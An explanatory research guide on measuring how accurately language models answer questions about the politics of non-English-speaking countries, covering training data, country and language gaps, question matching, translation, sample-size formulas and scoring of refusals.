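# Geographic and linguistic gaps in language model knowledge of non-Anglophone politics

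## What the gap is and how a model comes to know about politics

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions about the politics of almost any country in dozens of languages, but their accuracy varies. It tends to be lower for countries that seldom appear in their training text, and it can fall further when the user writes in a language with little text online. Many of the countries with the least accurate answers are outside the English-speaking world. Researchers have tried to measure how large these differences are, what causes them and how much newer models have reduced them.

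For example, a model with a gap correctly gives the share of seats that women hold in the British House of Commons but gives a wrong figure for the National Assembly of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, often with no sign of doubt. Each question has one right answer on a given date, and the World Bank publishes both figures.

One pair is weak evidence, since any model will get some figures wrong. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 systems released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, the same 2,225 questions about 11 World Bank statistics, such as the share of women in parliament, for about 200 countries. They scored each answer by its relative error, which is the difference between the model's number and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two. An answer of 30% when the World Bank figure is 40% has an error of 0.25. The average error was 0.316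 for North America and about one and a half times that for sub-Saharan Africa, and all 20 systems showed geographic disparities. Those systems are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but this is still the basic design for measuring the gap.

### How a model learns from text

Developers typically train a language model on 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training repeats these steps across the whole collection.

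Training adjusts a model's parameters rather than storing facts as a database would. Thousands of pages, in many different wordings, report who won the last British general election, and they all push the parameters in the same direction. Perhaps a dozen report who won the governorship of the Congolese province of Kasaï, and they have little effect. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model's output reflects how common or rare something is in the training text. The model usually produces an answer even when it has learned little about the subject, because training rewards likely-looking text, and a likely-looking name can be wrong.

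Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its training alone. Testing it requires cutting off web access. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, does this with factual questions on 41 subjects and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined.

A model can fail such a test even when its training text contained the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and had them complete the fact that followed, then asked about the same fact in differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed on 25–33% when they had to answer questions without first reasoning in writing. Obscure facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be in the parameters of the strongest models, but those models were often more than 25 percentage points worse at recalling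 them. Every fact came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text, so models would probably do worse on local politics that never reached an encyclopedia.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has seen no training data. Developers also publish a "reliable" cutoff, which the specifications of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) define as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both dates for that model fall in June 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, so none of them can answer from training about an election held that autumn.

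A model's reliable knowledge can end before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used answers to time-sensitive questions to estimate that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. A model can also give outdated answers because its training data contains more text about the old situation than the new one. In 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces and centrally run cities from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asked 16 models about units absorbed in the reform. When the prompt carried no date, 12 of them gave only the old map in 89–100% of their answers. Muse-Glimmer and three Claude models (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) did so less often. If the question had named the reform, most of the models that knew of it would have seemed up to date. The likely reasons for the outdated answers are that there are many pages about the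 old provinces and that effective cutoffs are earlier than stated ones, but the study did not measure training data.

Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a collection, for the model to read before it answers. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds their text to the model's input. The model can then describe last week's cabinet reshuffle in Kinshasa, provided that somebody reported it, the search engine found the report and the model read it correctly. Thin coverage can therefore still make answers worse. One of the 20 systems in the World Bank test, a 2023 model from Cohere, could search the web, and its results showed the disparities too. Users do not always know whether a model can search the web. Anthropic, for example, sells web search as a separate tool, which an organisation's administrator can switch off.

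### The country gap and the language gap

The country gap is the difference in accuracy between comparable questions about two countries, asked in the same language. The language gap is the difference in accuracy when the same question is asked in two languages. To tell them apart, a researcher has to use a crossed design, asking about every country in every language.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 questions on official statistics, mostly population and health, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked them in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. It tested eight models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3, Mistral Large 3 and two small models adapted to African languages. These are the average scores for English and for Yorùbá, the language in which the models did worst.

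| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Yorùbá | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the gap between questions about Britain and questions about Nigeria is 29 points. The gap between English and Yorùbá is 9 points for questions about Nigeria and 22 points for questions about Britain. A study that compared only English questions about Britain with Yorùbá questions about Nigeria would have found a 38-point gap, without being able to separate the effect of country from the effect of language. The country gap shrinks to 16 points in Yorùbá because the models do much worse on questions about Britain in Yorùbá than in English.

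The averages combine strong and weak models, which performed differently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered the British and American questions nearly as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy. The three strongest models still had a large gap between countries, scoring 66–79% on the UK and the US in English and 28–29% on Nigeria. These results call for some caution because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, and Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, graded the responses.

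Politics also covers more than statistics. When Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, it answered 97.7% of 642 political items correctly and 26.0% of 5,358 statistical ones. The facts it knew were prominent ones, such as capitals and leaders, so a test of only such facts would find almost no gap. Less prominent political facts are harder. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) audited a large set of statements that researchers had drawn out of GPT-4.1 and found that politics had the highest error rate of seven subject areas, 27.3%.

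### Language, media coverage and wealth

People often use "non-Anglophone" for countries that are little reported or poor, but language, coverage and wealth need to be considered separately. English is Nigeria's official language, yet the web carries comparatively little Nigerian text. Germany is not English-speaking but has abundant text online. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose official language is French, also has comparatively little text online.

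Common Crawl page counts give a rough measure of how much text each country's own sites supply. The March 2025 crawl holds 103.1 million pages under Germany's .de, 58.7 million under .uk and 1.6 million under Nigeria's .ng. Germany has about 65 times as many pages as Nigeria, with just over a third of the population. Congo's .cd is not on the published list, whose smallest entry has about 1.4 million pages. These counts miss the many sites that use .com. The United States, for example, has only 5.0 million pages under .us, fewer than Czechia has under .cz. The counts also don't show how many pages concern politics. Measuring media coverage, meaning how much is published about a country's politics in English or its own languages, takes a closer count.

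Models tend to be more accurate about richer countries, but the relationship is loose. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that the models' errors fell as a country's income per head rose, but income accounted for only 11–27% of the variation between countries, depending on the model. Seychelles is one of the richest countries in Africa per head and has English as an official language, yet Claude Opus 5 scored 29.4% on it, its second-lowest score for an African country. The model scored 54.0% on Uganda, which is far poorer, and its highest African score, 58.4%, was on Morocco, where English is not an official language. Seychelles has only about 120,000 people, and the world's press writes little about small countries. With about 120 questions per country, differences of a few points, such as that between Nigeria (36.0%)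 and Congo (31.2%), are too small to rank countries by.

Language is also a poor stand-in for country because many countries can share one, as the 29 countries where French is official do. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions whose answer depends on the country, such as who the first president was, without naming any country. In French, the answers favoured France, while Haiti, Congo and Mali came up less often than they would if the answers were spread evenly. Across the eleven languages other than English, about half the responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from its overlap with correct local answers. A Congolese user who writes in French may therefore get an answer that is right for France or the United States.

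### The language mix of training text

Few developers publish the language mix of their training data. Anthropic, for instance, lists broad sources such as public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the mix by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and running a language detector on the results, assuming that unprompted text mirrors training text. English made up 92.3% of the output for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3, compared with 43.0% of a sample of Common Crawl. Developers therefore seem to have used training data with a much higher share of English than the web they drew it from.

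The method roughly reproduces the ranking of languages that Meta reported for Llama 2, which supports the order of the languages better than the exact percentages. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that multilingual text made up 8% of Llama 3's training data, close to the share the estimate leaves for other languages. But Takase and Honda sampled small open models, and the mix of languages used to train the strongest models of 2026 could differ.

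The non-English text is also unevenly split among languages. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, breaks down FineWeb-2, a large public collection of non-English web text, by language. Russian makes up 13.26% of its documents and German 9.36%. Standard Arabic, the written language of more than twenty states, makes up 1.26%, slightly less than Czech.

These figures bear on the language gap more directly than on the country gap. A model trained on little Arabic text has had less practice with Arabic questions and has missed information found only on Arabic pages. But the figures do not show how much text is about Egypt or Iraq, some of which is in English. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of language datasets by country, similarly notes that English is so widespread that it gives little evidence of which country a text represents. Spanish and Portuguese together make up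 13% of FineWeb-2, yet *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America averaged under 0.2%. Arabic's small share of FineWeb-2 is still 57.8 million documents. Determining whether scarcity of text causes a given error requires a separate test.

### Errors of fact, omissions, slanted framing and bad forecasts

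A model can answer political questions badly in several ways, and a test that catches one kind of failure will often miss the others. Errors of fact are the simplest, because researchers can check the answer against ground truth, meaning the official or otherwise accepted record. Party positions can be checked this way too. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) gave models a proposition, a German party and an election year, and compared the predicted position with the party's own reply to the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice site. This measures whether the model gets the party's position right, regardless of the model's own leanings.

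An answer can be inadequate because of what it omits, even if every sentence in it is true. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission, so researchers need a list of what a good answer would contain. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) took its list from Wikipedia. It matched claims in models' answers with claims in the English and local-language editions, and found that the two editions were represented significantly unequally for 5 of 8 countries. Vague descriptions and outright refusals are also omissions, and a scorer who counts only wrong statements would give a perfect score to a model that always refuses. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) lists vagueness and refusal, along with invented figures, as the failures to expect when a model has little information.

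Slanted framing concerns emphasis, wording and whose account comes first. There is often no agreed record to check it against, so researchers look for inconsistency instead. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about the Aegean islands dispute in Turkish and Greek and compared the positions in the replies. One possible source of slant is the training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, collections that developers use for training. The presence of these articles does not show that any particular model repeats their framing.

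A forecast can't be graded when it is made. If a model gives a coup a 10% chance and the coup happens, the forecast may still have been reasonable, and only a large set of forecasts shows whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The events must also occur after the model's training ended, or the test measures memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee this, because data collected later, such as user feedback, can contain information about what happened.

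Researchers have looked for country and language gaps in how well models recall political facts, check claims, choose sources, answer questions and write summaries about news and voting, forecast conflicts and other events, and predict elections and public opinion. They have also looked at whether models' answers are consistent from one language to another.

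## Choosing the countries, languages and questions

Britain and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in language, wealth and media coverage, so a gap in how well a model knows their politics has at least three possible causes. A researcher can narrow these down by choosing countries that differ in one respect and are roughly alike in the others. This example uses the World Bank's high-income category to separate richer countries from poorer ones.

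| | Heavy coverage, high income | Heavy coverage, lower income | Light coverage, high income | Light coverage, lower income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English is a language of government | United Kingdom | India | Seychelles | Malawi |
| English is not a language of government | Germany | Brazil | Uruguay | DR Congo |

Comparing Germany with Uruguay mainly tests the effect of coverage, and comparing Malawi with Congo mainly tests the effect of language. One country per cell is too few for firm conclusions because each country has its own peculiarities, so a full study would put three or four in each. Coverage should also be measured by a count rather than judged by reputation, such as the number of news articles in a fixed year that name the country's parliament or head of government. English and local-language articles should be counted separately, since Brazil, for example, would probably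 rank much higher in Portuguese than in English.

A simpler way to hold language constant is to compare countries that share one. *Language over Content* (2025) paired Mexico with Spain, the United Kingdom with the United States, and South Korea with North Korea. But paired countries can differ in other ways, as the two Koreas do enormously in wealth and in how much people can publish about their politics.

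Researchers often choose what is convenient to test. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested what models know about parties in Japan and South Korea because they were the only non-Western Asian democracies with enough elections in its dataset of coded party manifestos, which covers 67 countries. It also included only each country's four largest parties, after a pilot showed that models knew little about minor ones. These choices were reasonable for that study, but testing only well-documented countries and large parties will underestimate the gap between countries.

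If one aim is to see whether models know their home country best, the test also needs questions about the countries where their developers are based. Afolabi and colleagues found no such advantage for the three American models they tested, which scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the United States than on the United Kingdom. They could not check Qwen3 or Mistral Large 3 in the same way because they had no questions about China or France.

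### Matching questions by function

Researchers have to start with a function, such as leading the executive, and then find the office that performs it in each country, because political offices differ between countries. "Who won the last presidential election?" works for Nigeria but has no answer for the United Kingdom, where a monarch is head of state and the prime minister governs with the support of the House of Commons. "Who is the prime minister?" has an answer for Congo, but the president is more powerful there.

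| Function | Nigeria | United Kingdom | DR Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the executive | President | Prime minister | President |
| Runner-up in the contest for power | Second-placed presidential candidate | Party with the second-most seats in the Commons | Second-placed presidential candidate |
| Runs public finances | Finance minister | Chancellor of the Exchequer | Finance minister |
| Lower house | House of Representatives | House of Commons | National Assembly |

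Political scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES) puts the same questions to voters in many countries after national elections. CSES's *Module 4 Questionnaire* (2011) asked which party came second in seats in the lower house, or in the only chamber if the country had just one. After a presidential election, the national team could list candidates instead of parties, and it had to name the round if there was more than one. To identify the finance minister, voters chose between the person in office at the time of the election and three other prominent members of the same cabinet.

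Some questions don't apply to every country. Mor-Lan and colleagues accepted "not applicable" as the correct answer when they asked about the first president of a country that has never had one, provided it was clear that no answer existed. Afolabi and colleagues could not ask about a census in a country that has never held one. For their 54-country set, they kept the mix of subjects and answer types constant and let the individual questions vary across countries.

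Questions with the same function can differ greatly in difficulty between countries. Gidengil and Zechmeister (2016), in *The Tough Decision to Remove Political Knowledge from the CSES Module 5*, reported that 94.2% of German respondents knew which party had come second, compared with 19.1% of Mexicans and 4.1% of Thais. Even when the answer was the same everywhere, as with the name of the UN Secretary-General, 61.4% of respondents in Switzerland answered correctly, compared with 4.3% in Mexico. In earlier surveys the national teams had written their own questions to hit set levels of difficulty, but in one round only seven countries managed it. The CSES then dropped the questions. It had wanted to separate informed from uninformed voters within each country, but uneven difficulty can also distort comparisons of a model's scores between countries. The researcher should record how obscure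 each answer is, so that the analysis can adjust for it.

Every country needs the same proportion of questions about names and about figures, since models usually do better on names. On Afolabi and colleagues' Nigerian questions, models got 59.8% right on eleven items about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and 8.6% on figures from the 2024 health survey. If one country had more questions about names and another had more about figures, the test would show a gap between them even for a model that knew both countries equally well.

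### Fixing the ground truth

The usual record for election results is the electoral commission's published count, and for seats, votes and changes of government it is the parliamentary record. Party positions are harder to establish. The manifesto data in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* measure how much a party wrote about an issue but not which side it took. The German voting-advice answers in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* do give the party's side, for 4,788 positions from 64 parties. A model that always answered "agree" would score 47.5% on these positions, and any report of accuracy on such data should include that baseline.

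Questions about conflicts and protests need event data, in which coders turn reports into dated entries. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records incidents of organised violence that killed at least one person, while ACLED also records protests and clashes without deaths, so the two will give different totals for the same country and year. Both include only events that somebody reported, so their coverage is likely to be thinnest in the countries where models also have the least text to learn from. A model could therefore lose marks for describing a real clash that the coders never heard about.

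Reputable sources disagree on ordinary statistics as well. Afolabi and colleagues found that the World Bank and national health surveys give different fertility rates, so they used one source per indicator for every country. They also fetched the values with software, which ruled out copying errors and figures invented by a model. Official tables contain mistakes too. *ViAdminShift* compared the Vietnamese statistics office's table of old and new communes with a mapping that programmers had independently built from government texts, and settled each disagreement by checking the legal resolutions. The official table had three wrong codes and one missing entry, while 32 entries in the independent mapping contradicted the resolutions.

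There may be no legal text that settles a political dispute. After Congo's presidential election of December 2018, the electoral commission declared Félix Tshisekedi the winner and the constitutional court upheld the result. The Catholic Church, which had sent tens of thousands of observers to polling stations, said the official figures did not match its own. Researchers who ask "Who won?" must either reward a model for answering with a contested claim or mark "Tshisekedi" wrong and so judge the election themselves. It is better to ask "Whom did the electoral commission declare the winner?", which has one right answer whatever the true count was. A second question can ask who disputed the result and on what grounds.

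Leaving out disputed contests would remove hard questions mainly from countries with contested elections and make the country gap look smaller than it is. Scoring the disputed contests separately avoids this.

### Dating the questions

Each question needs a date, because the answer to one like "Who is the finance minister?" can change with any reshuffle. Dates also affect models' answers. Most models with knowledge of Vietnam's 2025 merger of provinces still give the old provinces when a question is undated. In *ViAdminShift*, adding just a date to the question raised the share of answers that gave only the new province from 11% or less to as much as 100% in 14 such models.

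The date should go in the question itself. When the researchers put the current date only in the system prompt (the standing instructions sent before the user's message), 10 of 12 models with reasoning switched off still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on, an "as of" phrase in the question eliminated such answers for seven of eight models. These percentages are rough because the follow-up used 80 addresses and one run per model. Dated questions measure what a model knows, but users seldom add a date, so a study of the answers they receive should also ask undated versions.

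The dates must fall safely before the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested only models whose developers publish a cutoff. When there is no published date, or no reason to trust it, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using the model's release date as the upper limit, since the weights normally do not change after release. That limit suits forecasting tests, which need events the model has never seen. But a recall test needs events the model has certainly had the chance to see, so the risk is that the actual cutoff is earlier than the developer says. *LLMLagBench* found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because developers add knowledge at different stages of training.

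*TiEBe* (2025) tested recall of notable world events in models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy fell and refusals rose for events of 2023–2025, the period in which the models' training data ended. A researcher who includes GPT-OSS-120B, whose reliable knowledge seems to end in September 2023, would do best to ask all models only about events up to that date, or else report results by year.

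Differences in election dates also make countries harder to compare. The last national election before September 2023 took place in February 2023 in Nigeria and in December 2018 in Congo. A model could in principle have learned from nearly five years of text about the Congolese vote, but only a few months' worth about the Nigerian one. Asking about each country's last three elections evens this out.

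### Translating the questions

A bad translation makes a question harder, which can look like a language gap in the results. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on the same questions translated by people and by Google Translate. Every model's average score was lower on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of its score on the human ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the apparent difficulty of individual languages shifted by up to 12 points.

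Automatic checks do not catch every translation error. *Do You Know About My Nation?* used Google Translate for its question templates and GPT-4 for names and answer options, then translated 1,000 questions per language back into English and compared the wording. Language experts also rated those questions for grammar, fluency and coherence, with an average score of 4.55 out of 5, but a fluent question can still call a party by a name that nobody in the country uses. Some multilingual tests have more basic faults. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes one whose makers translated questions and answers separately, which left grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian, and corrected only about a fifth of the machine translations by hand.

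Political questions need a native speaker who follows the country's politics to check three things in particular:

- **Party names.** A literal translation may not be the name voters know. Parties also rename themselves: South Korea's United Future Party, one of the four in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, became the People Power Party within months of the 2020 election. The question should use the name from the date it asks about, and the marking key should list the others.
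- **Transliteration.** Ukraine's president is Zelensky, Zelenskyy or Zelenskiy in English. The key has to accept every common spelling, and users of some languages often leave out accents, which is why *ViAdminShift* includes 400 addresses typed without them.
- **Titles.** "Chancellor" in a British question means the finance minister. A translator who writes *Kanzler* in German has turned it into a question about the head of government.

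The right word also depends on the purpose of the test. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which would have revealed the country the question was about. "Knesset" is the better word in a test of recall, which names the country anyway.

The CSES requires each national team to have its questionnaire independently translated back into English, and asks teams that share a language to work on the translation together. Afolabi and colleagues instead had native speakers write the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. This avoids the stiff phrasing of translated text in the languages where models are weakest.

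### The crossed design

Even careful translation does not change what the questions are about. A set of English questions translated into French tests how well a model handles French, but not what it knows about Mali.

Mor-Lan and colleagues make this argument by separating linguistic fluency, which is writing good text in a language, from localization, which is fitting the answer to the place where the user lives. Their 44 questions, such as how many seats the parliament has, name no country. Annotators collected 2,156 correct answers in 12 languages, for 49 combinations of country and language. To measure the pull of the United States, the researchers calculated:

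US bias = (share of responses that include the American answer) − (share of correct local answers that happen to match the American one)

Subtracting coincidental matches matters because the correct answer for another country is sometimes the same as the American one. Indonesia's legal drinking age, for example, is listed as 21, as in the United States. The average bias over the 32 models was 0.24, ranging from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Questions about the state and country, the group closest to politics, had the highest bias of any subject, at 0.30. For these questions, 40.6% of responses included the American answer, compared with 10.3% expected by coincidence. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model replied in fluent French with the date of the American constitution.

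The measure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts responses that give the correct local answer but add the American one. These were the most common kind, at 17.5% of responses. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one entirely. The study also covers only seven French-speaking countries. Still, the models' fluency did not guarantee that their answers fitted the user's country, and naming the country did not fully solve the problem. When prompts named the country, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers.

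Translated questions are good enough for some purposes. Hupkes and Bogoychev wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages from locally popular Wikipedia pages, and these ranked models in the same order as translated English questions did. But a single model's score in a given language could be up to 22 points higher or lower depending on which questions it got. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. After allowing for model size and general skill in the language, scores on a translated English exam helped to predict scores on locally written Swedish admission and professional exams, which cover widely taught subjects. They did not significantly improve predictions for 1,292 questions on Swedish people and events. Those were also the only questions without multiple-choice options, so the format may explain part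 of the difference.

Locally written questions cover the knowledge that matched questions miss, and some already exist. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 from native sources in 11 language groups, and Thellmann and colleagues took 668 of their questions from Denmark's official citizenship exams. But locally written questions don't support a fair comparison between countries, since one team's questions may be easier than another's. A sound test therefore uses matched questions, with one version per country, to measure the country gap. It also asks local questions in both English and the local language to measure the language gap.

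In the crossed part, each model answers 250 questions about each of eight countries in five languages. These 10,000 answers per model cost little to collect. The 8,000 translations, each checked by a native speaker, cost much more. Templates reduce that cost, because a sentence like "Which party came second in seats in [chamber] at the [year] election?" needs translating only once per language, and the names can come from a checked list.

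Testing only some combinations of country and language is risky because the effect of the question's language varies by country. *CUS-QA* (2025) asked questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine in each of the three countries' languages and in English. Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about Czechia about equally well in Czech, Slovak and English, but for Slovakia and Ukraine it generally did better in English than in the local language. Testing only Czechia would have led a researcher to conclude that the choice of language hardly matters.

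If the budget allows, a condition that asks questions in the local language but requests answers in English is worth adding. Afolabi and colleagues did this with their Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages, and average scores changed by no more than 2 points in any language. Difficulty writing answers in Yorùbá or Igbo therefore did not explain the models' failures.

### How many questions

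Suppose that a model is right 85% of the time about one country, and the researcher wants to be able to notice if it is right only 75% of the time about another. The usual standard is a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing model scores, uses this kind of calculation:

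n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of questions per country, p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The first term is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.315, and the divisor is 0.10² = 0.01. This gives 7.85 × 31.5, or about 247 questions per country. Detecting smaller gaps requires many more questions.

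| Accuracy on the two countries | Questions needed per country |
|---|---|
| 85% and 65% | about 70 |
| 85% and 75% | about 247 |
| 85% and 80% | about 900 |

With 100 questions per country, a real gap of 10 points would reach statistical significance about 43% of the time. Many published comparisons use samples of about this size or smaller, including the per-broadcaster comparisons in the European Broadcasting Union's study of AI answers about the news.

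The formula assumes independent questions, but political questions often are not independent. Ten questions about one election result may all depend on whether the model learned one table. The Nigerian set, drawn mostly from one report, is an extreme case. A standard correction multiplies the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between success on one question and success on another from the same source. With five questions per source and ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the researcher needs about 445 questions instead of 247. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the margin of error on popular tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas for margins of error become unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, especially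 when the questions are grouped, and recommends a Bayesian model that treats each group separately. Asking the same question ten times does not make up for having too few questions, because it only measures how consistent the model's answer is.

Comparing many countries raises the risk of a false alarm. Seven comparisons with the United Kingdom, each at the 5% level, carry a roughly 30% risk that at least one shows a gap by chance. Dividing the 5% level by seven corrects for this but requires about 390 questions per country.

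Measuring the language gap takes fewer questions, because each question appears in both languages and its difficulty cancels out. If switching to Hausa turns 14% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy again drops 10 points, but about 133 questions are enough to detect the drop.

### Faults and how they show

Most design faults leave a recognisable pattern, so it pays to read the wrong answers before calculating anything.

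| Fault | Pattern in the results |
|---|---|
| Each country tested only in its own language | A large gap that shrinks when the same questions go in English |
| Questions only about famous people and events | Scores near 100% for almost every country |
| Poor translation | One language scores low on every country, including well-known ones, and the errors gather on questions containing names |
| Events too close to the cutoff | Wrong answers name the previous office-holder |
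| Country left out of the question | Wrong answers are right for the United States or for a larger country with the same language |
| Many questions from one source | The gap changes sharply when that source is removed |
| Marking key too narrow | A native speaker accepts answers that the software rejected |

Marking faults can greatly distort scores. In the tests by Hupkes and Bogoychev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on English questions because it kept replying in a form that the marking software could not read. Taken at face value, its scores showed a 24-point advantage for asking in the local language, and the researchers left the model out of that part of the analysis. In the same tests, Tagalog ranked as the second-easiest of the 31 languages, ahead of many with far more text online, most likely because the Tagalog team wrote easier questions.

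Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance. Sabiá-3, one of the models in *TiEBe*, often declined to answer even about events well before its cutoff. Counting each refusal as an error would make this look like missing knowledge. The CSES surveys had a similar problem with voters, since those in Thailand and Mexico tended to say "don't know" where those in Austria and Germany guessed. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately for each country avoids this confusion.

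## Testing recall of political facts

To test what a model knows without looking anything up, researchers send each question in a new conversation with web search and other tools switched off. They usually do this through the developer's programming interface, because a chat app may search the web without the user noticing or carry over details from earlier conversations. They should also record the exact version of the model, since developers often replace versions under the same brand name.

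### Open questions and multiple choice

A test can ask the model to write the answer or to pick it from a list. Multiple choice is easy to mark, but it rewards luck. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

On a test with four answer options, a model that knows 80% of the facts about Britain and 40% of those about Congo, and guesses at random on the rest, would score 85% on Britain and 55% on Congo. Guessing shrinks every gap in knowledge by a quarter, so the 40-point gap here becomes a 30-point gap in scores. The formula (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 estimates the share of facts the model knows.

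Multiple-choice options can also help a model recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that models that could not answer a question when a familiar relation was reversed could still pick the answer from a list. An analyst who asks for the name of Congo's finance minister doesn't supply a list of candidates, so open questions are closer to normal use.

Open answers are harder to mark, and software can easily misread them. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* had models answer in prose and end with a one-line verdict in a fixed format. The researchers also tried software that searched the prose for a word like "most" and took the nearest party name. To compare the two methods, they put the correct answers in the prompt, so they knew what the models should say. The fixed line recovered the right answer 95.6% of the time, and the prose search 72.3%. A researcher who relies on prose searches could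 therefore find a gap between countries that comes partly from the marking, for example if models write longer and more hedged answers about unfamiliar countries.

A loaded question can assume something false. For example, "Which party does Nigeria's prime minister belong to?" assumes that Nigeria still has a prime minister. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) uses both direct and loaded political questions, because a model may know a fact and still fail to correct a user who has it wrong. A recall test should separate the two kinds.

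### Refusals and repeated questions

The way a test counts refusals can reverse the ranking of models. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* asked models to rate, on a four-level scale, how much a Japanese or South Korean party's manifesto emphasized an issue, and to say so if they were not confident. These are the results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
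|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4% | 69.4% | 4.2% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.8% | 25.0% | 54.2% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 16.7% | 82.0% | 1.4% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet ranks behind DeepSeek-V3 when only right answers count, but ahead when each wrong answer loses a point, scoring −4 to DeepSeek-V3's −43. With that penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The best penalty depends on the use. Someone drafting a briefing for a minister would probably rather have a blank than a wrong name, while someone looking for leads to check might not mind a few wrong ones.

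Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is a noisy measurement. Researchers can ask each question five or ten times in separate conversations and record the share of correct answers. They can also reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but some developers no longer allow this.

Asking a model the same question several times also gives a rough warning of error. Moayeri and colleagues asked their questions about country statistics five times and checked whether the models' answers varied more for the countries they got most wrong. The correlation was 0.75 for population, 0.39 for women's share of seats in parliament and about 0 for output per worker. A model that gives five different figures is probably wrong, but it can also give the same wrong figure every time.

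### Country statistics

Moayeri and colleagues gave each of their 20 models an instruction, a worked example about Switzerland and a question, and told it to reply with only a number. Software extracted a number from 88.9% of replies, and the researchers left out the rest, including refusals. They checked 945 of the extracted numbers by hand and found that 98.7% had been extracted correctly.

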